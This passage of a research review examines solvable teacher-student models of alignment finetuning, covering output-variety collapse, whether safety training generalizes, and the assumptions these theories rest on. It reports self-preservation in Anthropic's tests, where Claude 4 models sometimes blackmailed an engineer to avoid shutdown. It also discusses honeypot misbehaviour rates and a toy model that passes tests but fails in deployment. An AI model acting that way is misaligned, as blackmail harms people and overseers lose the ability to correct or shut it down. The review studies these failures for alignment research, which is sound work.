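Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) found in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* that most of the loss of variety happens before the model is trained on a reward, which is where the theories of this loss start. They studied two open model families, OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) and Tulu 3 (8 billion), whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training: pretraining, finetuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning.

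The models had to produce random outputs in 15 tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. The researchers started each answer with one of 100 phrases, ranging from a drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is". They collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase, which gave 100 distributions for each model on each task.

In the base models, the distributions varied widely with the phrase. After finetuning on examples, all 100 phrases gave nearly the same distribution, which closely matched the base model's distribution for one particular phrase. Samanta and colleagues call that base model distribution the seed distribution. They defined its main answers as the most likely ones that together make up 90% of its probability. By the end of training, the share of probability on those answers was 1.43 times the base model's for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tulu 3. Preference training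 and reinforcement learning mostly shifted probability among answers that were already common.

The later stages fit the tilted distribution reasonably well, since a digit that has become rare would stay rare if all digits earned equal rewards. With equal rewards, though, the formula doesn't explain why the common answers became even more common. A reward that slightly favours popular numbers could explain this, as could the softmax drift described by Sinha and colleagues, which favours answers that are already likely.

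The first collapse doesn't fit any of the reward-based mechanisms, because it happened before any reward was involved. It also differs from the mode collapse those theories describe, in which answers to a single prompt become less varied. In the first collapse, the prompt has less effect on the answer. For example, suppose a model always answers 1 after one phrase and 7 after another. If finetuning makes it answer 1 or 7 with equal probability after both, its answers to each phrase are more varied than before, but they no longer depend on the phrase.

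A shared readout might explain the loss of sensitivity to the phrase. Examples written in one assistant style would all push the shared weights in the same direction, until small differences in the prompt hardly affected the output. Nobody has built a solvable model of this or tested it on the random-number tasks.

There are also reasons to doubt that finetuning selects a distribution already in the base model. The researchers chose the seed after finetuning, by taking whichever of the 100 base distributions was closest to the finetuned ones. Among 100 varied distributions over the six sides of a die, one will probably be fairly close to almost any other distribution. A seed from one model family also predicted the other family's finetuned distribution, which Samanta and colleagues take as a sign of a general regularity. The same selection effect could contribute to that result, as could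 a bias toward certain numbers in the text that both models learned from.

The exception was picking a number from 1 to 500, where the share of probability on the seed's main answers fell. With 2,000 samples, there are only four per number on average, so the main answers are hard to identify. For open-ended tasks such as naming a random colour, the researchers couldn't find a seed and used the average finetuned distribution instead. Later training still concentrated probability on that distribution's main answers.

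Samanta and colleagues compare the whole process to crystallization, with finetuning on examples as the moment when a crystal begins to form. But they had only one checkpoint before that stage and one after it, in two models of nearly the same size, so any change would look abrupt. The random energy model also wouldn't predict a sharp transition here, because the transition's sharpness depends on the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is only 6.2 for 500 numbers.

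### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Emergent misalignment is a case of finetuning that generalizes too well. Developers usually have the opposite problem, where good behaviour learned in one setting doesn't appear in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic dealt with one such failure in the company's Claude models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models working on their own with access to tools sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

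Their explanation is that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, so in a situation this training hadn't covered, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Similarly, the linear student relies entirely on pretraining when inputs are orthogonal to the finetuning data. Real inputs overlap with that data at least a little. In one scenario, the AI misbehaved considerably more often when it had a name other than Claude, so safety training seems to have partly carried over through the name.

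Kutasov and colleagues then finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of "honeypots", scenarios that tempt the model to act unethically to achieve its goal.

| Finetuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that resist the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
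| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Direct practice lowered the test score, especially when the responses included good reasons, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit that the data hadn't targeted. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on that audit, even though its dataset was 28 times smaller than the largest honeypot set.

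This result would contradict the toy models if overlap meant similarity in topic and format. Practice honeypots look far more like the test than a chat about a copyright dispute does, so they should have helped more per example. The result fits the toy models only if the relevant overlap is more abstract, such as in how the model weighs a moral choice. That is plausible, especially since Askin and colleagues found that the task matters more than the topic. But this reading makes the theory hard to refute until someone measures the overlap.

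The two datasets also differ in how their responses were produced, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of situation. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. For the honeypot data, the researchers added instructions when generating responses and then removed them before training. Without the rewriting, the advice data lowered misbehaviour only to 19%. In teacher-student terms, much of the improvement came from a better teacher rather than better-chosen inputs.

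The preference model that Anthropic used at the time was a poor teacher in the same sense. Filtering the honeypot responses by its scores gave worse results than a simple check that the response resisted temptation. The researchers attribute this to the model's poor judgement of good behaviour in these scenarios. In the solvable models, this corresponds to a judge whose weights point in the wrong direction.

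More diverse training environments also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions, which were useless for the task, and more varied instructions to chat-based reinforcement learning environments. Behaviour in the honeypots then improved somewhat faster during training, although the users' requests were unchanged.

The extended version of the three-weight network gives the same result. A hundred copies of one training input move the output on an untrained input no further than a single example does, because the copies share a first-layer weight as well as the readout. A hundred different inputs move it much further. This could also be why training on thousands of similarly structured honeypots generalized so little to other situations, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

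### Changing the starting point

In another set of experiments, the researchers changed what the model learned before alignment finetuning. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories, unrelated to blackmail, in which an AI behaves well. After generic chat training, the rate of blackmail was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

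In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness. This differs from the linear student with more examples than weights, whose final weights don't depend on its starting weights. But it fits the tilted distribution, where documents and rewards each multiply the odds of blackmail by a separate factor. If reinforcement learning divides those odds by 20, a model that starts at a 65% blackmail rate ends at 8.5%, and one that starts at 19% ends at 1.2%.

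Kutasov and colleagues converted the same documents into chats and found that the model learned less about the constitution from the chats. They suspect that language models usually learn facts from documents, while chats mostly teach them how to use what they know. The toy models can't explain this difference, because the student has a single list of weights, with no separation between knowing something and acting on it.

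Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from experience with newer models, not an experiment, so it can't be compared with a particular percentage. It is still a useful corrective to Kutasov and colleagues, who worked mainly with two older and smaller models and acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about scale.

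Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that the researchers didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

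Both assessments can be right. An agent that trains a model against deception and then finds less deception on a new benchmark has shown that the training carries over to new tests of a known problem. Lindsey's concern also covers contexts the training didn't anticipate, and Claude 4's blackmail was a failure in such a context.

A method from Zhang and colleagues could help predict which contexts those are. Before finetuning, they measured how much of a test prompt's internal activity lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activity. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the training prompts' shifts could reconstruct the test prompt's shift, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. In the last layer, it explained 26%. The same measurement on Anthropic's data would show whether the advice conversations overlap with the audit situations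 more than the practice honeypots do, as the toy models would require.

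## Which assumptions make the models solvable, and do they hold for language models?

The solvable models usually predict the direction of an effect in language-model experiments correctly, but they predict its size correctly much less often. The assumptions that make the models solvable may be one reason. Some of them barely affect the results, others change the results, and a few have no clear meaning for a language model.

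### Gaussian inputs

A weighted sum of Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, so the student's and the teacher's answers to a new input follow a joint Gaussian distribution. This distribution depends only on the lengths of the two weight vectors and their overlap, so a few order parameters are enough to describe it.

Real inputs aren't Gaussian, but the difference often disappears in large models, much as a sum of many small random effects approaches a bell curve whatever the individual effects look like. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2024), in *Universality in Transfer Learning for Linear Models*, proved this for a linear student that starts from pretrained weights and has more weights than examples. Their result is an example of Gaussian universality, which means that training on the real inputs gives the same test error as training on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. The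 main conditions are:

- The examples are independent, and n/d stays fixed as the model grows.
- The inputs have no extreme outliers in any direction (a bound on moments up to the sixth).
- The squared length of an input hardly varies from one input to the next.
- No combination of the training inputs nearly cancels.

Images from a common type of image generator meet the second and third conditions, and Ghane and colleagues take this as a sign that the conditions are realistic. It is less clear whether text meets them.

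If all input coordinates have equal variance, their error formula is the one given earlier for the linear student, so the range of sample sizes where finetuning does harm doesn't depend on the inputs being Gaussian. They also derive the best n/d below one, which is 1 − σ/|w* − w0|, or 0.5 in the earlier example.

The covariance still matters. Suppose half of the 1,000 coordinates have nine times the variance of the other half, and every coordinate contributes equally to the base model's error of 0.4. With 500 examples, the general formula gives an error of 0.50 instead of 0.30, so finetuning increases the error. The student has close to one example per high-variance coordinate, which moves it toward the peak in error. Universality therefore preserves the form of the theory, but a developer would need the real covariance to locate the thresholds.

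Squared loss makes universality easier because the average squared error depends on the test inputs only through their mean and covariance. Language models train on a different loss, and for more general losses, *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022) requires the trained weights to point in a direction along which the inputs look Gaussian. Training can violate this condition by finding a direction in which the data have distinctive structure.

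Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) show such a failure in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*. They used inputs whose coordinates followed a distribution with two separate peaks. With squared loss, the Gaussian theory predicted the test error correctly even though the student's answers didn't follow a bell curve. When they mixed in some absolute loss, the prediction failed. Their own theory, which rests partly on a conjecture, splits each answer into a Gaussian part and a part that comes from the average trained weights and can have any shape.

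Whether the Gaussian theory holds also depends on the form of the teacher. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied a student with a layer of random features, where the numbers of features and examples both grow like d². They compared two teachers for which the theory makes identical predictions. The predictions were right for the teacher that spread its rule over many directions, but wrong for the teacher that used a single direction, unless training and testing both used squared loss.

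This failure is relevant to alignment because toy models usually represent intended behaviour as a single direction. Wen and colleagues recovered the correct errors by treating the teacher's few directions exactly and everything else as Gaussian. The LoRA model of Duranthon and colleagues already separates the new direction w* from the Gaussian scores in this way.

Less is known about language models. *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2026) proves that the centred output of an attention layer has the same bulk spectrum as a suitable Gaussian matrix. This result doesn't give the test error of a trained transformer.

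Universality also doesn't justify the assumption, in the theories of best-of-k and over-optimization, that rewards follow a bell curve. Those results depend on the few highest-scoring answers, which lie in the tail of the reward distribution, and two distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different tails.

### A teacher that the student can copy

If the teacher and the student have the same form, a perfect student exists, and theorists can measure how far the trained student is from it. Physicists have studied the case where no perfect student exists, which they call an unrealizable rule, since at least the early 1990s.

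Suppose a linear student learns from a teacher that answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of w*·x. The best linear fit is 0.80 times w*·x, which explains 64% of the variance in the answers. In the high-dimensional limit, the remaining 36% acts like label noise, even if every label is correct. Duranthon and colleagues also use random noise to represent what their attention layer can't capture.

This substitution works for inputs from the training distribution but can fail outside it. When w*·x is 3, the linear student outputs 2.4 and the teacher outputs 1. The student overshoots on every such input, so the error doesn't average out. The mismatch between a language model's behavior and what its developers want is probably also systematic.

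Most of the models also have a single, fixed teacher. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* describes earlier work by Miyoshi and Okada in which an imperfect teacher moves around the true one, and the student can outperform the imperfect teacher. The judge discussed earlier, with an overlap of 0.9, was at a squared distance of 0.2 from the intended behaviour. If its error keeps changing direction and averages to zero, a student that learns the average ends up at a squared distance of 0.01. Many raters with different biases may therefore do much less harm than one rater with a constant bias.

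Tahir and colleagues warn that deep linear networks may also miss effects that depend on nonlinearity or depth. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language-model finetuning is nearly linear in the weights. If the weights move very little, the change in the output is approximately the weight change times the output's gradient at the starting weights. The linear theory then applies, with each input replaced by its gradient. This is a good reason to take the linear models seriously for short finetuning that changes the weights little, but a weaker one for long runs, in which the features themselves may change.

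### Model size and data that grow together

Letting n and d grow with their ratio fixed removes the randomness of individual datasets, but it requires a value for d. Setting d to the number of weights, the obvious choice, gives absurd results. Guo and colleagues damaged refusals in models with at least 7 billion parameters using 100 examples, or one example per 70 million weights. Even if each example counts as 500, that is one per 140,000 weights. The linear student with equal variances would then close only 1/140,000 of its initial gap, so its behaviour would hardly change.

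The relevant d must be much smaller, perhaps the number of directions in which the gradients are large. There is no agreed way to count these directions, so a developer can't tell whether a finetuning run is on the safe or the harmful side of the peak at n = d.

The choice of limit can also determine whether an effect exists. Ingrosso and colleagues found that transfer disappears in very wide networks under the standard scaling but not when width and data grow together. Gaussian equivalence holds for random features when the number of features and the number of examples are proportional to the input dimension d, but it can fail when both are proportional to d².

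There is better evidence that we can learn something useful about real networks from infinite-width limits. Theorists used such a limit to work out how to scale learning rates and other settings with width, so that developers can tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. Lavie and colleagues report that a width of about 500 is often enough for this. This success supports taking width to infinity, but it doesn't show that the ratio of examples to weights determines how finetuning generalizes.

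### Training that reaches the optimum

If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the theory can describe the end point without modeling the path to it. Most proofs about the replica method cover this case.

The simplest form of the method assumes that every pair of copies of the student has the same overlap. Yoshiyuki Kabashima conjectured the resulting formula in 2008, and *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models* (2020) proves it for data matrices with no preferred directions and convex losses, for which training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

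In *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) extend the proof to nonconvex losses with Gaussian inputs. They first prove that no student can have a loss below a certain value. They then prove that a message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly refines its estimates of the weights, reaches that value. The proof requires a stability condition, which one can check from the order parameters. When the condition fails, the simple replica formula is known to be wrong.

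These theorems cover students with one vector of weights. Duranthon and colleagues' two-stage LoRA theory combines methods that they say are proved in similar settings and conjectured to extend to theirs. By contrast, the formula for the tilted distribution does not use the replica method and holds for any base model and any reward.

A proof about the global minimum doesn't show that training will reach it, as the specialization transition and PPO's distance from the reward frontier illustrate.

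The end point can also depend on the optimizer. Ghane and colleagues consider both ordinary gradient descent and mirror descent, a family of algorithms that each find the exact fit closest to w0 according to a different measure of distance. Developers usually train language models with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and Simon and colleagues list why these work so well as an open question. The claim that finetuning changes nothing outside the span of the training inputs therefore needs checking for these optimizers.

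### One reward and independent examples

Most of the reward theories assume that a single number captures how good an answer is. A developer can combine several criteria into one number by adding them with fixed weights, but disagreement between people is harder to represent. Suppose half of the raters give an answer +1 and the other half give it −1, while everyone gives a second answer 0. Both answers average 0, so training treats disagreement the same as indifference. A single reward also cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

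The theory assumes that examples are independent, so it treats each one as new information. Finetuning sets often contain near-copies, because developers generate many examples from one template or one model. Suppose the linear student from the earlier example has 900 examples, made up of 450 distinct examples that each appear twice with the same label. The exact fit is the same as for the 450 alone, so the error is 0.30 instead of the 0.95 it would be with 900 independent examples. Duplicates help here only because they move the student away from the error peak at n = d. A student with few examples would learn less from duplicates than from the same number of new examples.

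*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) gives precise error formulas for a penalized linear student whose examples have arbitrary correlations. It also corrects a standard method for estimating test error from the training data, for cases where the label noise has the same correlations as the inputs. These formulas are for a fixed dataset, so they don't cover reward training, where the model generates its own data and each update changes the examples it generates next.

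### Which quantities can anyone measure?

Even with a correct theory, we can't make predictions about a language model without values for the theory's order parameters, and some of these are much easier to obtain than others.

| Quantity in the theory | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average difference in log-probability between the finetuned and base models, over the finetuned model's answers |
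| Number of comparisons or samples | A simple count |
| Spread of rewards | Standard deviation of the proxy's scores for the base model's answers |
| Label noise | Partly visible in how often people disagree about the same example |
| True reward | Only the score from a judge that researchers trust more |
| Examples per weight, n/d | No agreed value of d |
| Overlap with the intended behaviour | No agreed counterpart |

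The assumption in the last row is the most serious problem for the teacher-student models. No language model exists whose weights define the intended behaviour. Even if one did, the cosine between its weights and another model's would be a poor measure of how similarly the two models behave, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs.

Researchers can compare internal representations instead, but Simon and colleagues point out that there is no single way to compare them. Different methods capture different aspects of the representations, so two models can appear to converge under one method but not another. Inner products of gradients and overlaps in internal activity are both reasonable measures, but they may disagree. Test scores can't replace these measures, because in the LoRA model the student with the better overlap sometimes has the worse test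 error.

Theories of reward optimization are easier to test than theories of why a lesson generalizes, because a developer can measure how far optimization has gone and how quickly the proxy reward is rising. The true reward is hard to measure in both cases.

### A model that recognizes a test

Nearly all solvable models draw test inputs from the same distribution as training inputs. Test error is then the same as deployment error by definition, so these models can't help anyone judge how far to trust a safety test.

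The models can include a signal that distinguishes tests from deployment. Suppose the input is (1, 1) during training and testing and (1, −1) in deployment. A linear student starts with both weights at zero and learns to output 1, which stands for refusing a dangerous request. Gradient descent sets both weights to 0.5. The student then passes every test but outputs 0 in deployment, because the two inputs are orthogonal and so training on the first never changes its output on the second.

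This shows how good behaviour could depend on a cue that happens to be present in every test. It doesn't represent a system that recognizes a test and behaves well in order to pass. Such a system would need a goal and some understanding of how people will use the result. The student has neither, and adding weights or examples wouldn't supply them. The solvable models of finetuning also leave out that a language model may write out a plan before it acts, and that its actions change what it sees next.

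Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory. They compare theory to physics and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they expect research on the mechanisms inside trained networks to connect the two. Most of that connection is still missing for questions about deception.

### Mechanism or analogy?

The best defence of simple models is that they were never meant to copy a language model. Simon and colleagues argue that solvable networks show researchers which mechanisms to look for, much as the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom did in physics. A theory of one component can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole, as with the rules for reusing training settings across networks of different widths.

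That example also sets a standard for solvable models, which should make predictions that can be checked. Developers use the rules to predict which settings will work in a larger model, and they soon find out if the rules are wrong. The hydrogen atom became important in physics in the same way, because the numbers calculated for it matched measurements.

Explanations of alignment finetuning can often be adjusted to fit whatever result occurs. If the trained behavior generalizes to new situations, one can say that the representations overlapped, and if it doesn't, that they didn't. The linear student is just as flexible if one chooses the noise level and the effective d after the experiment, because it can then predict that finetuning helps, hurts or does almost nothing. A result gives little support to an explanation that would have fit the opposite result equally well.

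This objection applies to the use of the models, not to the theorems, and it isn't unique to alignment. Neural scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as a power of its size or the amount of training data. Simon and colleagues say that predicting the exponents in advance is a decisive test for any theory of these laws, and that no existing theory can do it reliably in realistic settings.

In a fair test of the overlap account, researchers would choose the measure of overlap before finetuning. They could use some combinations of topic and task to estimate how much behaviour changes with overlap, then predict the change on the remaining combinations. They would also need a simple baseline, such as prompt similarity measured by an ordinary text-comparison model. If the baseline predicts equally well, the theory has not improved the predictions.

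Researchers could already run a fair test for reward optimization. They would sample about a thousand answers per prompt from a base model, score them, and use the tilted distribution to predict the reward, the KL divergence and the variety of answers at several moderate values of β. Then they would train a model at each β and compare the results with the predictions. If the trained models reached the predicted reward but their answers were much less varied than predicted, the objective alone couldn't explain the loss of variety.
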